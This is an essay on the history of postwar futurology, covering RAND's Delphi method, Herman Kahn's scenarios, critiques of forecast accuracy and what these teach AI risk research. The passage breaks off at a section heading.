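# What the rise and decline of postwar futurology teaches AI risk research

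## What postwar futurology was and why AI risk research resembles it

Futurology was an effort to study the future systematically, and it was strongest between about 1950 and 1975. Its practitioners worked in military think tanks, universities, ministries and international associations on both sides of the Iron Curtain. Some forecast technologies or built computer models of the world. Others wrote accounts of possible wars or ran workshops in which citizens described the society they wanted. Around 1970, publishers released 80 to 120 books a year on the subject in English alone, according to a count in the historian Elke Seefried's *Shaping Tomorrow's World*. By the end of the 1970s, the field had lost much of its scientific and public following.

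AI risk research is the study of whether and how advanced AI could cause large-scale harm, and how to prevent it. It relies on several methods that futurologists developed or popularized, so futurology's rise and decline may hold lessons for it.

### Origins

Many of futurology's methods came out of the Second World War, when Britain's navy and the US Office of Scientific Research and Development applied mathematics to military planning, a practice known as operations research. After 1945 much of this expertise moved to RAND, a think tank that worked for the American military. RAND's researchers used computer simulation and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what an opponent chooses. They also borrowed from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. They mainly studied nuclear war between two armed powers, for which there were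 no past cases to examine.

The techniques spread from defence into civilian government. The historian Jenny Andersson recounts in *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World* (2012) that officials there hoped for a clearer view ahead in economic and social policy. Seefried names two causes of futurology's rise besides the Cold War. The first was rapid change in aerospace, nuclear research and computing, which made experience seem a poor guide to the future, while computers seemed a better one. The second was the long postwar boom and the reform movements of the 1960s, which encouraged the belief that people could choose among futures. Olaf Helmer, a mathematician at RAND, expressed the new attitude in 1967: "The future is no longer viewed as unique, unforeseeable, and inevitable." He saw instead many possible futures, whose probabilities researchers could estimate and, to some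 extent, change. The Soviet bloc had its own version, "prognostics", which grew out of state planning and had sections in the academies of sciences.

The word "futurology" is older than most of this activity. Ossip Flechtheim, a Marxist political scientist who had fled Nazi Germany, coined it while teaching in the United States in the 1940s. The exact year is uncertain. SF Encyclopedia's *Futurology* (2011) gives 1943, but Flechtheim's biographer Keßler (2007) dates the first essay on the foundations of research into the future to 1945. In his essay *Futurology*, which the writer Alvin Toffler reprinted in 1972, Flechtheim conceded that the subject would fail the test of an exact science and left readers to decide whether to call it "prescientific".

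Around 1960 the French political scientist Bertrand de Jouvenel coined another word, "futuribles", from *futurs possibles*, by which he meant "those descendants from the present state that now seem to ..." The Ford Foundation, an American philanthropy that wanted to strengthen liberal social science in Europe against Marxism, funded his project of the same name until 1967. The project made him the main link between the American forecasters and their European counterparts.

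### Three approaches under one name

People who called themselves futurists disagreed about what they were doing, and Seefried sorts them into three styles of thought. These differences matter when judging the field, because a failed prediction counts far more against someone who promised to predict than against someone who refused to.

Helmer represents the empirical-positivist approach, which treated the future as something science could investigate with data, models and expert judgement. In 1964 Helmer and a colleague, Theodore Gordon, presented what they regarded as a general theory of prediction. Helmer later said that it would let researchers handle social and political problems "as confidently as we do with problems in physics and chemistry". The practical basis was his more modest argument that experts have tacit knowledge, a feel for their subject that they cannot fully spell out,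 and that predictions drawn from it were more reliable than any comparable alternative. RAND's Delphi method collected that knowledge by putting repeated anonymous questionnaires to a panel of experts.

De Jouvenel represents the normative-ontological approach. It was normative because the inquiry covered which future would be good, and ontological because it also covered what sort of thing the future is. De Jouvenel held that only the past yields facts, so nobody can know the future the way a historian knows a treaty. That is why *The Art of Conjecture* (1964) has "art" in its title where Helmer would have put "science". De Jouvenel thought careful conjecture could show people the alternatives while they still had time to choose.

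The journalist Robert Jungk belonged to the critical-emancipatory approach, whose adherents thought the first group was helping the powerful take possession of the future. According to a text in a volume that Jungk edited in 1969 with the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung, government departments, military establishments and large corporations had ordered and financed at least four-fifths of the work. Jungk's remedy was the "future workshop", in which people who would be affected by a decision, such as the residents of a neighbourhood, discussed their fears and wishes and took part in the planning.

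The empirical-positivist style dominated the 1960s. During the 1970s "futures studies" became the preferred name, and it now usually refers to the strand that explores many possible and desirable futures without trying to predict one. Two former presidents of the World Futures Studies Federation told Andersson that at a 1972 congress in Bucharest, a Communist Party representative objected to the "s" in "futures" because party doctrine allowed only one future.

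"Futurology" had no settled meaning. American newspapers used it for forecasting, while in West Germany it suggested the left-wing, emancipatory kind. A 1967 East German dictionary reserved it for the attempts of "bourgeois scientists and planners in imperialist states" to foresee how capitalism would develop. Andersson calls all the strands futurology, and the word has that broad sense below.

### A short timeline

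| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1943–45 | Flechtheim writes the first essays on the study of the future |
| 1946 | Helmer joins RAND |
| 1961 | Futuribles begins work in Paris and Geneva and starts a journal |
| 1964 | Gordon and Helmer publish RAND's long-range forecasting study; the American Academy of Arts and Sciences asks the sociologist Daniel Bell to lead what becomes the Commission on the Year 2000 |
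| 1966 | The World Future Society opens in Washington |
| 1967 | Herman Kahn, formerly of RAND, and Anthony Wiener publish *The Year 2000* |
| 1968 | The Berlin Center for Futures Research, the Institute for the Future in the United States, the Club of Rome and the journal *Futures* all start |
| 1969 | The journal now called *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* starts |
| 1972 | The Club of Rome's report *The Limits to Growth* appears; East and West found a joint institute for systems analysis near Vienna |
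| 1973 | The World Futures Studies Federation adopts its statutes in Paris |
| Late 1970s | Scientific and public attention falls away |

Historians differ by a year on some of these dates. Andersson, for instance, dates both the Club of Rome and *Futures* to 1969. Either way, most of the institutions appeared within about twelve years, and the decline began soon after the last of them.

### Forecasts, scenarios and what can be checked

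A forecast is a statement about the future with a probability or a range attached, such as "a 30 per cent chance of a permanent lunar base by 1990". A scenario is a worked-out story of one possible future, and it may have no probability attached. Readers easily mistake a scenario for a forecast. Names, dates and causes make the mistake more likely because they make the story more convincing, but they also make the story less likely to come true in full. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 35 per cent.

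Expert elicitation is any structured way of getting numerical judgements from experts, such as the Delphi method. The results need careful reading. For example, Andersson reports that 25 per cent of the experts in the 1964 RAND study described a nuclear war as highly probable. This figure is the share of experts who held that view, not the panel's estimate of the chance of war.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance to each of 100 events is well calibrated at that level if about 70 of them happen. Testing calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, so the test is almost useless for judging a single forecast. A 10 per cent chance of war, for example, is compatible with either outcome. A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. Someone who knows only that it rains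 on three days in ten, and so forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning, will be well calibrated but of little help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

Flechtheim saw part of this difficulty early. Following the philosopher Bertrand Russell, he distinguished between the probability an actuary can calculate from many similar cases and the degree of belief a rational person would give to one particular claim. Much of what interests people about the future is of the second kind. He illustrated this with two successful predictions. A generation before 1914, Friedrich Engels had foreseen a long two-front war in the trenches, with stalemate in the west and defeat and revolution in Russia. In 1933, H. G. Wells predicted that a German-Polish conflict over Danzig would start a second world war, and he was off by only a few months. Flechtheim admired Engels's forecast because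 it combined trends that Engels had reason to think decisive, but he suspected that Wells's success was close to pure luck. This distinction between the forecasts is sensible, but one correct prediction cannot show whether the method behind it was good, and Flechtheim was giving his own opinion of the reasoning after both men had turned out to be right.

### Standing and use

When people say that futurology lost credibility, they may mean that it lost its standing among scientists or its use to policymakers. A field has standing when researchers in other fields accept its methods, build on its results and appoint its members to posts. It has use when policymakers ask for its work, pay for it and consider it in their decisions.

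Seefried finds that futurists in West Germany won access to the federal government but raised expectations there that they often could not meet. Andersson's essay *The Future Factory* (2019) describes how research on the future moved out of the established social sciences in the 1980s and 1990s, while futurists gained clients in a fast-growing market for paid advice about the future.

Neither kind of credibility guarantees accuracy. Andersson argues that a forecast often serves to give governments and companies a common picture to coordinate around. It can do this whether or not it comes true. A field can likewise lose its reputation for reasons that have little to do with whether its warnings were sound.

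### Why compare it with AI risk research

AI risk research resembles postwar futurology mainly in the kind of evidence available to it. A catastrophe caused by advanced AI would have no precedent, so no one can work out its probability from the frequency of past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Researchers can study existing systems, but to draw conclusions about future ones they also ask experts for their judgement, extend trend lines, and write scenarios that connect one development to the next. RAND's analysts faced a similar problem with nuclear war in the 1950s and used many of the same methods.

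AI risk research also inherited some things directly from postwar futurology. Andersson's 2019 essay names artificial intelligence among the fields into which research on the future moved. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) said that few well-known explorations of advanced AI, among them books by Nick Bostrom, Max Tegmark and Ray Kurzweil, had used rigorous methods from futures studies, and recommended the Delphi method and scenario planning. A research agenda, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), thanks the anonymous participants in a Delphi. RAND is working on the subject again. Its report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) deals with forecasts of AI that could match people across most intellectual work, and RAND paid for it out of operating income and philanthropic gifts and grants.

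The comparison could still mislead. Futurology is a tempting example because it declined, and anyone who starts from a known failure will find resemblances to it in almost any young field. Other kinds of forecasting also rely on models and judgement and have kept their standing. The fields also differ in what they study. Kahn and Wiener wrote about whole societies a third of a century ahead, whereas AI researchers can experiment on predecessors of the systems that worry them. Political or economic causes that would not recur may also explain part of futurology's decline.

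The safeguard is to ask the same questions about each case, old or new. What exactly did its authors claim, and did they give a probability or a date? Could anyone check the claim, and did anyone? Who paid for the work, and who used it, for which decisions? How did scientists, officials and the public receive it? The questions about checking need to be answered before the one about reception, because a hostile review may show that a forecast was bad, or only that it was unwelcome.

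## The Delphi method: RAND's expert questionnaires

In a Delphi study, an organiser sends a questionnaire to experts who never meet, summarises their answers, and sends the summary back with a second questionnaire so that they can reconsider. Researchers at RAND developed the method in the late 1940s and early 1950s for military problems, such as estimating how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists three basic features: the organiser does not reveal who holds which opinion, controls what the group learns between rounds, and expresses the group's view as a statistic, such as the median.

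RAND's researchers kept the experts' answers anonymous to avoid the faults of committees. In a committee, a confident speaker can win support for a weak argument, members hesitate to give up a position they have taken in public, and people drift towards the majority view. The researchers hoped that experts could still exchange reasons without these pressures.

### The 1964 study

The method became famous through *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), which tried to forecast the next fifty years. Its six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. RAND employed 35 of these and used another seven as consultants. Most of the 82 were engineers, physical scientists or mathematicians; only nine were social scientists.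 Participants included Bertrand de Jouvenel and the novelists Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 people per panel replied in each round.

Gordon and Helmer argued that governments already plan schools, cities and weapons decades ahead, and that these plans depend on somebody's intuition about the future. In their view, if planners cannot avoid intuition, they may as well collect it systematically from people who know the subject.

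### One question through four rounds

In the first questionnaire, members of the science panel named inventions and discoveries that they thought were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer condensed the replies into 49 items, including chemical control over heredity.

In the second round, each respondent divided 100 percentage points among time intervals according to how likely the item was to become reality in each. The organisers then calculated the year by which each respondent gave the item an even chance. For example, someone who put 35 points on the years before 1986 and 30 on the years from 1986 to 1997 would reach 50 halfway through the later interval, in about 1991. For heredity, the median of these years was 1993, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1982 to 2033.

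The organisers judged that the panel already agreed reasonably well on ten of the 49 items, told the panel so, and invited objections. From the other 39 they used their own discretion to choose 17 to pursue, including the one on heredity. They reworded it as the possibility of controlling hereditary defects through molecular engineering, and told the panel that its members agreed it would happen but disagreed about when. Anyone whose new date fell outside a stated range had to give a reason. The median date moved to 2000, with quartiles of 1989 and 2015.

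Before the last round, the organisers told respondents why a minority expected control to come later or never. The minority argued that doctors would have to intervene in the embryo while it was out of reach in the womb, so they would first need a way to grow embryos outside it. The organisers also reworded the question again, asking only when control over *some* hereditary defects would be feasible, whether or not society accepted it.

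| Item | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control over heredity | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Wide use of personality-changing drugs | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

*Median years, with quartiles in brackets.*

Both the question and the people answering it changed between rounds, so the first row isn't clear evidence that the experts reasoned their way to agreement. In every panel, more than a third of the participants answered only one questionnaire, and in five of the six panels only about a fifth or fewer answered all four. Gordon and Helmer only conjectured that the sharper wording had helped to narrow the range, and they were even less sure why the median had moved. In the second row, the median for personality-changing drugs moved 67 years closer in two rounds, which shows how much could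 depend on changes in the wording and the participants.

The heredity forecast was fairly accurate. In 2000, doctors in Paris reported that gene therapy had restored the immune systems of infants with an inherited deficiency. They had modified the infants' bone-marrow cells after birth, so they did not face the obstacle the minority had raised. The drugs forecast is harder to judge because it is unclear whether antidepressants count.

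Across all the repeated questions, the final gap between the quartiles was typically five-eighths of the original one. The gap was wider for events expected further in the future. If the median date was *x* years away, the middle half of the answers ran on average from about two-thirds of *x* to five-thirds of *x*. For an event with a median date of 2000, that range was 1988 to 2024.

These ranges measure how far the experts disagreed, not how unsure each of them was. Ten people can all name 1990 as the even-chance year while thinking the event could easily come in 1970 or 2050. Gordon and Helmer partly addressed this by asking some panels for a second date, the year by which they were 90 per cent confident the event would have happened. That date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-chance year.

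### The automation panel on intelligent machines

Several of the automation panel's forecasts concerned machines that would do intellectual work, and most of their dates have now passed.

| Forecast | Median date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic decision-making in management and national planning | 1979 (1977–1997) | Common in business, though the wording is too loose to date its arrival |
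| Automatic translation | By 1984 | An everyday tool, some decades late |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | AI systems solve much harder problems, but reached this level only in the 2020s |
| A brain–computer link that extends a person's intelligence | 2010 (1985–2600) | Implants let some paralysed people operate computers, without making anyone more intelligent |

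The IQ item originally concerned computing machines "becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", and at least a quarter of the panel answered "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced this with a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the last round, they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. That brought the median to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

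They offered this as an example of clear wording producing agreement, but the experts had agreed on a different and much easier question. They could have done so without changing their views of computers at all. The one real advantage of the new wording was that people could later check the forecast. Even the later quartile date passed without such a machine, and the date the panel had converged on was about thirty years too early.

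Almost all the panelists thought automation would cause very serious unemployment, and a third expected social upheaval. But most trusted countermeasures such as retraining and new kinds of jobs to prevent severe disruption.

### The chance of a major war

The war panel estimated the probability of another major war. In the report's summary, Gordon and Helmer give the medians as 10 per cent within ten years and 25 per cent within 25 years, though later in the report they put the second figure at 20 per cent. Andersson's statement that 25 per cent of the experts thought nuclear war highly probable looks like a garbled version of the 25 per cent median probability, as the report contains no such count of experts.

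The panel answered in June 1963 and again in January 1964, and its estimates dropped from the first round to the second. No one who answered both rounds raised the ten-year figure. Members thought that a war, if it came, would most likely grow out of a political crisis (45 per cent) or a smaller war already under way (37 per cent). They gave inadvertence 11 per cent and a surprise attack with no preceding crisis 7 per cent.

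Panel members also proposed 42 measures for preventing war, and then estimated how far the probability of war would fall if governments vigorously pursued the ones members favoured. The panel's median estimate for the ten-year period fell by 75 per cent, but the typical member expected a reduction of only 25 per cent. Both figures can be right. Suppose three people start with estimates of 10, 10 and 1 per cent and end with 2.5, 7.5 and 1 per cent. The group's median falls from 10 to 2.5 per cent, a reduction of 75 per cent, but the individual reductions are 75, 25 and 0 per cent, so the median reduction is 25 per cent. Gordon and Helmer reported both results, but they seem to have used the larger reduction in their picture of 1984, in which the right policies could raise the chance of avoiding a world war from 80 or 85 per cent to 95 per cent.

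No major war of the kind the panel feared broke out in the next 25 years, but a single outcome cannot test such an estimate.

### From modest claims to large ones

Gordon and Helmer wrote that "no claims are made, or can be made" for the reliability of these predictions. They conceded that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, that too many participants had joined or left along the way, and that volunteers from other panels had diluted the answers of the real specialists. They had also failed to press dissenters for their reasons, so some unusual views disappeared before anyone examined them. They defended the method by arguing that a planner who consults experts casually faces worse versions of the same problems.

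They took the most trouble over one panellist's objection that a published forecast can change the thing it forecasts. They replied with a mathematical argument that an honest forecast can still be possible. Let *f(x)* be the true probability of an event once somebody has announced that its probability is *x*. A forecast is consistent if *f(x) = x*, meaning that the event has the announced probability after the announcement. Suppose the chance of a war would be 60 per cent if everyone believed it impossible, and that each ten points of announced risk frightens governments into reducing the real risk by five. Then *f(x) = 0.6 − 0.5x*, and a forecast of 40 per cent is consistent, because announcing it lowers the risk to 40 per cent. As long as the response has no sudden jumps, at least one consistent forecast must exist.

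This argument answers the charge of logical circularity but gives the forecaster little practical help. Finding the consistent value requires knowing how governments will react, which may be harder to judge than the original question. Gordon and Helmer also admitted that a respondent might slant an answer to influence events, and their argument does not prevent that.

Three years later Helmer was promising much more. He now hoped to handle social problems as confidently as those of physics and chemistry. In *The Future of Science*, published under his full name (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967), he proposed applying the techniques of the physical sciences, along with Delphi and game theory, to social and political problems. In *Prospects of Technological Progress* (Helmer, 1967), a paper for a conference in Tokyo, he wrote that the rewards of "social technology" might equal or exceed those of the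 technologies that came out of physics. He still described human control over the future as marginal, but thought that some of his listeners might live to see war become obsolescent.

Helmer's forecasts had also become more confident. He called it "virtually certain" that by 2000 there would be a permanent colony on the Moon and people would use personality-affecting drugs as widely as alcohol. The same list included more sensible forecasts, such as a population above five billion, portable video telephones and an economy almost without cash. His confidence came partly from the space panel, which had expected a permanent lunar base by 1984, about twenty years away. By the typical ratio of 1.8, its members would have been 90 per cent confident of one by about 2000. The panel was already overconfident, and Helmer left out the warning that had accompanied its answers.

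### Sackman's critique

By the early 1970s, companies, universities and governments had carried out hundreds of Delphi studies, but very little criticism of the method had appeared in print. The most thorough attack, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), came from inside RAND. Barry Boehm, a computer scientist there, was convinced that an evaluation was overdue, and the US Air Force paid for it. Sackman examined about 150 studies and judged the method by the standards that the American Psychological Association and other professional bodies had set for questionnaires and experiments on people.

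Sackman found that organisers seldom defined "expert" by criteria that another researcher could apply. There was also considerable evidence that experts and laypeople often gave indistinguishable answers. This undermined Helmer's justification for Delphi, which rested on experts' tacit knowledge. Sackman also objected that vague questions produced ambiguous results, and that organisers presented respondents' snap judgements on complicated matters as systematic prediction.

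Sackman was harsher about the convergence between rounds. Delphi's supporters saw it as experts learning from each other, but he called it "manipulated group suggestion". The 1964 study gives this some support. Gordon and Helmer themselves described the feedback as a milder, anonymous form of social pressure. Their questionnaires also made dissent more work than agreement, because only respondents whose dates were far from the middle had to justify them. A busy person might well move to the middle just to avoid that work. But the range of dates also narrows when someone moves after reading a good argument. The range alone doesn't show which happened, so a narrower range is weak evidence that the group has become more accurate.

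Sackman's most damaging point was that nobody compared the answers with independently established facts. Until someone did, he argued, the accuracy of the answers had to remain suspect. He advised institutions, companies and governments to stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had established its principles.

Sackman's advice went further than his evidence. He had concentrated on the method and had not surveyed all its applications, and he acknowledged that he had "suggested, but not proven" that most Delphi results were unreliable. A planner who drops Delphi still needs another way to forecast, but Sackman did not systematically compare it with alternatives such as trend extrapolation, simulation and scenarios. Delphi's failure to meet the standards for a psychological test does not show whether it is better or worse than a committee.

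### Checking the forecasts

In *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, Helmer (1977) noted "a slight disenchantment" with such work and tried to answer it. He argued that planning always involves uncertainty, so forecasts can be worth having even if they improve plans only slightly. He thought people should judge a forecaster by how well the forecasts separate unavoidable uncertainty from uncertainty that better information would remove.

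This is a reasonable test, but a method could pass it only if its probabilities were roughly right. Helmer's evidence was Robert Ament's 1970 survey of Delphi forecasts made some years earlier. Ament published it from the Institute for the Future, which Helmer had helped to found. According to Helmer, when panels had given events a 60 per cent probability of occurring by then, for example, about 60 per cent of those events had occurred.

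The forecasts were well calibrated on this check, which was the kind of external check that Sackman wanted. But it compared the 1964 study with a similar one from 1969, so it covered only the first five of the 50 years in the original study. The events due that early were an unusual selection, because many were already under way in 1964 and some had official schedules. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the space panel agreed remarkably closely about the next 15 years, and attributed this to the firm timetable its specialists expected to keep. Someone who knew NASA's launch plans could forecast the late 1960s well without any special insight into the 1990s. The check also couldn't yet detect even large errors in the forecasts for 2000.

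Small samples also make it hard to judge a panel's calibration. If a perfectly calibrated panel gave each of 20 events a 60 per cent probability, anywhere from 8 to 16 of them could easily happen. Space events are even less informative because so many depend on a single budget. When one happens on time, the others tend to as well, so a dozen successes may be little more evidence than one.

The weapons panel's answers show why distant dates were so much harder to forecast. Gordon and Helmer asked its members when each weapon would be ready if work continued as usual, and when it would be ready under a crash programme. For more than half the weapons, the members expected a crash programme to at least halve the wait. When they had to give a single date, they also had to guess whether governments would launch such a programme, and their forecasts typically became 30 per cent less precise. A fifty-year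 forecast depends on many such decisions. For example, the United States cut spending on crewed flights to the Moon after the Apollo landings, and the permanent base was never built.

Other forecasts were also wrong. The science panel's median date for controlled fusion power was 1986 and its later quartile was 2000, but no commercial fusion power station is running in 2026. The panel expected general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases in 1994. The population panel forecast a world population of 5.1 billion in 2000, but the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Extending the past trend would have been more accurate than the panel's forecast, whose entire range lay below the extrapolated curve.

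RAND's own retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), was more favorable. Bauman wrote that many of the predictions came true, including artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automated translation. By this standard, a forecast is correct if the thing exists by 2020, however late it arrived, but most of the value of a dated forecast lies in the date. Bauman was also harsh on one forecast, counting the control of gravity as a clear miss although its median date was still decades away.

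*Should we trust the oracle?* (1977), published in the same year as Helmer's defence, reports a less favourable check than Ament's. Contributors to a 1969 Delphi study reviewed their own forecasts with hindsight. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. This check covered a slightly longer period than Ament's and its result was worse, though neither is enough to settle whether the method works.

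Helmer thought part of the remedy was to consider how events affect one another. In "cross-impact analysis", experts also estimate how far each event would raise or lower the probability of every other one. Cheap fusion power, for instance, would make large-scale desalination more likely. This addresses a fault in the 1964 study, but experts would have to estimate 2,352 such effects for a list of 49 items, using the same intuition that the method was meant to correct.

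### Experiments on the method

Laboratory experiments avoid the long wait. Dalkey and other RAND researchers gave groups "almanac" questions, whose factual answers the participants were unlikely to know but could estimate. The organiser could see at once whether a second round brought the group closer to the truth. Estimating an existing number may have little to do with forecasting, so Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, gave 40 short-range prediction questions to eight groups of about 20 students and graduates. Thirty-two of these questions later had satisfactory answers, and Delphi worked at least as well on them as it had on almanac questions.

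In 1999 the decision researchers Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi groups were generally more accurate than ordinary discussion groups and than the average of people who answered once with no feedback. They were not consistently better than groups organised in other structured ways. Rowe and Wright warned that the laboratory version differed from the original. Experimenters often used students instead of specialists and fed back only a median or an average, without the reasons behind people's answers.

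So Sackman was too quick to dismiss the procedure. Anonymous questioning with feedback seems to produce better answers than a meeting, at least for questions where someone can check the answer fairly soon. But the experiments cannot provide evidence about fifty-year forecasts. A better procedure can extract more of what a group knows, but perhaps nobody in 1964 knew much about when a machine would pass an IQ test.

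### Delphi as a way of reaching agreement

People kept using Delphi despite Sackman's advice. Japan's government has used it in large surveys of future technology since 1971, and many organisers of expert surveys still use its anonymity and feedback. It is now especially common in medicine, where most Delphi studies do not try to predict anything. Doctors use it to draft guidelines when clinical trials are missing or contradictory. Researchers use it to decide which outcomes every trial of a disease should measure, or what a published trial report must contain.

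In the 1980s, RAND researchers also worked with the University of California, Los Angeles, on a method for deciding when a medical procedure is appropriate. A panel of doctors, usually nine, reads a review of the evidence and rates the procedure for many types of patient on a scale from 1 to 9. The members then meet, see how their ratings compare, discuss the differences and rate again in private. Researchers usually call this a modified Delphi because the meeting removes the full anonymity of the original method.

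A medical Delphi normally measures how far a specified group of people agree on a recommendation after seeing each other's answers. Many organisers set the threshold for agreement beforehand, often at 70 or 80 per cent. Readers can check the level of agreement as soon as the study appears. Some of Sackman's complaints still apply, since the result depends on who sits on the panel and how the organisers phrase the questions. Agreement among doctors also doesn't guarantee that a treatment works. Many doctors recommended hormone therapy to protect older women from heart disease until a large American trial in 2002 found no such protection.

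## Herman Kahn and the forecasts of The Year 2000

While some RAND researchers were polling experts, their colleague Herman Kahn was working out in detail how a nuclear war might begin, spread and end. Kahn, a physicist and mathematician, called these accounts scenarios, after the plot outlines of plays and films. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) traces scenario planning to Kahn and his associates in the 1950s. They used it to convince the US Air Force that a conflict with the Soviet Union could unfold in many ways, some much less bad than others.

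### Thinking about nuclear war

Kahn's 1959 lectures at Princeton University became *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which sold 30,000 copies, according to Hudson Institute's *Herman Kahn*. He argued that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe of limited size and that preparation could make it smaller. One table paired American death tolls with economic recovery times, ranging from 2 million dead and one year to 160 million dead and a hundred years. Given shelters and advance planning, Kahn thought the country might in some circumstances tolerate the loss of its major cities and perhaps even 20 million casualties. Survival mattered for policy because he wanted the United States to be able to deter serious provocations as well as direct attacks, and an enemy would believe a threat of nuclear attack only if the country could survive the retaliation.

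In *Agonising Misappraisal*, the physicist Rudolf Peierls (1961), who had helped to start Britain's atomic bomb project, accepted that the book's calculations were probably correct but rejected the assumptions behind them. Kahn assumed that a rational attacker would aim at military bases and spare the cities. He expected production to fall only in proportion to the resources destroyed, although the loss of one essential part can stop a whole industry. He also assumed that a government would survive to ration food and petrol. Worst of all, he had studied radiation, physical destruction and casualties as if each occurred alone, and he admitted to "some doubts" about their combined effect. They would occur together in a real war, so his estimates of recovery times had little support.

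Much of the public anger had nothing to do with these assumptions. In *Scientific American*, James Newman called the book "a moral tract on mass murder" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher*, 2005). Kahn's ideas were fairly conventional at RAND, but his jokes and cheerfulness in presenting them appalled people. His later book *On Escalation* arranged international conflict as a ladder of 44 steps, from diplomatic quarrels to all-out war. Reviewing it in 1965, The New York Review of Books suggested that readers were horrified because they feared that nuclear war would become more likely as it came to seem more ordinary. Kahn answered that governments would take these risks anyway and had better understand them.

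His work did not make nuclear war seem acceptable to every reader. Reason's *On Herman Kahn* (2005) quotes the editor Norman Podhoretz, who thought it a better argument against relying on the balance of terror than anything the pacifists had written. Peierls finished the book convinced that disarmament was necessary.

### What Kahn wanted from a scenario

In 1961 Kahn co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation near New York. Its clients included the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense, according to Time's *The Shape of Tomorrow*. In the mid-1960s he began to turn from military strategy to the long-term future of whole societies.

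Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener, a sociologist, explained the method in their book *The Year 2000*. *The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn and Wiener, 1967), an adapted extract, argues that writing a scenario forces analysts to deal with details that an abstract discussion can easily skip. Scenarios can also serve as artificial case histories where real cases are scarce, as they were for nuclear war. And they can show political, military and psychological factors acting together. Peierls had complained that Kahn's calculations failed to show how the effects of bombs would act together. A scenario can at least describe fallout and a food shortage occurring in the same week, though its author still has to guess how one affects the other.

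Critics objected that scenarios could be dangerously unrealistic. Kahn and Wiener replied that a scenario "is not used as a predictive device", and that people should criticise bad scenarios rather than the method. Their reply was partly fair, but it made the method very hard to fault. An author would look prescient if a scenario resembled later events, and could otherwise say it had never been a prediction.

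### Bell's commission

*The Year 2000* began as work for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' Commission on the Year 2000. The social psychologist Lawrence Frank proposed in January 1964 that the Academy study the problems of the year 2000, and the Carnegie Corporation, a philanthropic foundation, paid for the resulting commission. Daniel Bell chaired it, and Kahn was one of about thirty members. They first met in October 1965 and wanted a common set of projections to argue from, which Kahn's institute agreed to write. *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the Academy's journal *Daedalus*, contains a short version along with papers and transcripts from the commission. The book came out later that year with an introduction by Bell.

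Bell wanted the government to stop discovering problems such as poverty and air pollution only after they had become severe. He thought no reliable methods of prediction existed, "even in technology", and complained that the press was turning a serious effort into a craze about gadgets. Yet the same issue of Daedalus printed Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred technical innovations they called "almost certain", including programmed dreams and individual flying platforms.

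Other members asked how anyone would check such work. The political scientist Fred Iklé argued that a prediction is useful for guidance only if it helps someone choose between courses of action, and that much current writing about the future merely satisfied curiosity. The oceanographer Roger Revelle asked whether anyone had tested the social and economic models by hindcast, which means running them over past years and comparing the results with what happened. Revelle also made a checkable forecast that by 2000 the air would contain about 25 per cent more carbon dioxide than in 1900, and this proved almost exactly right. He was much less sure of the effect on temperature, which he put at anywhere from a few tenths of a degree to three or four degrees.

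### From a baseline to eight variations

Kahn and Wiener started with thirteen long-term trends, such as the growth of scientific knowledge, urbanisation and the increasing capacity for mass destruction. They then projected population, national income and other quantities to 2000. This "surprise-free" projection assumed that no great war, depression or revolution would interrupt the trends. They developed it into a "Standard World", then changed its main political themes to produce eight "canonical variations". Countries cooperated more closely in two of these and turned inward in three. The other three were more violent, though still without a large central war.

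Kahn and Wiener did not think the surprise-free projection was likely. They explained that, out of a thousand possible futures, it might have a probability well below 1 per cent and still be more probable than any other. They also pointed out that hardly anyone speculating in 1900 or 1933 would have foreseen the main events of the next third of a century.

Some of the forecasts were good. Kahn and Wiener predicted a world population of 6.4 billion in 2000, much closer to the actual 6.1 billion than the 7.2 billion they would have reached by extending current trends. Their economic projections were too optimistic, at least for the United States. They put its national product in 2000 at about $1,500 billion to $4,000 billion in 1965 dollars. Their best estimate, near the top of that range, implied growth of close to 5 per cent a year, about the rate of the early 1960s boom. Actual growth was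 nearer 3.4 per cent, which put the economy at roughly $2,300 billion, within the range but far below the best estimate.

*The Year 2000* did worse on the political map. Its Standard World of 2000 still contained the Soviet Union, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia, and every variation assumed few if any border changes among the older nations. Two variations included an "eroded Communist movement". The authors had disclaimed prediction, so calling this a failed forecast would be unfair. But planners use scenarios to prepare for a range of outcomes, and these eight covered a narrow range for a book about the next 33 years.

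### Scoring the hundred innovations

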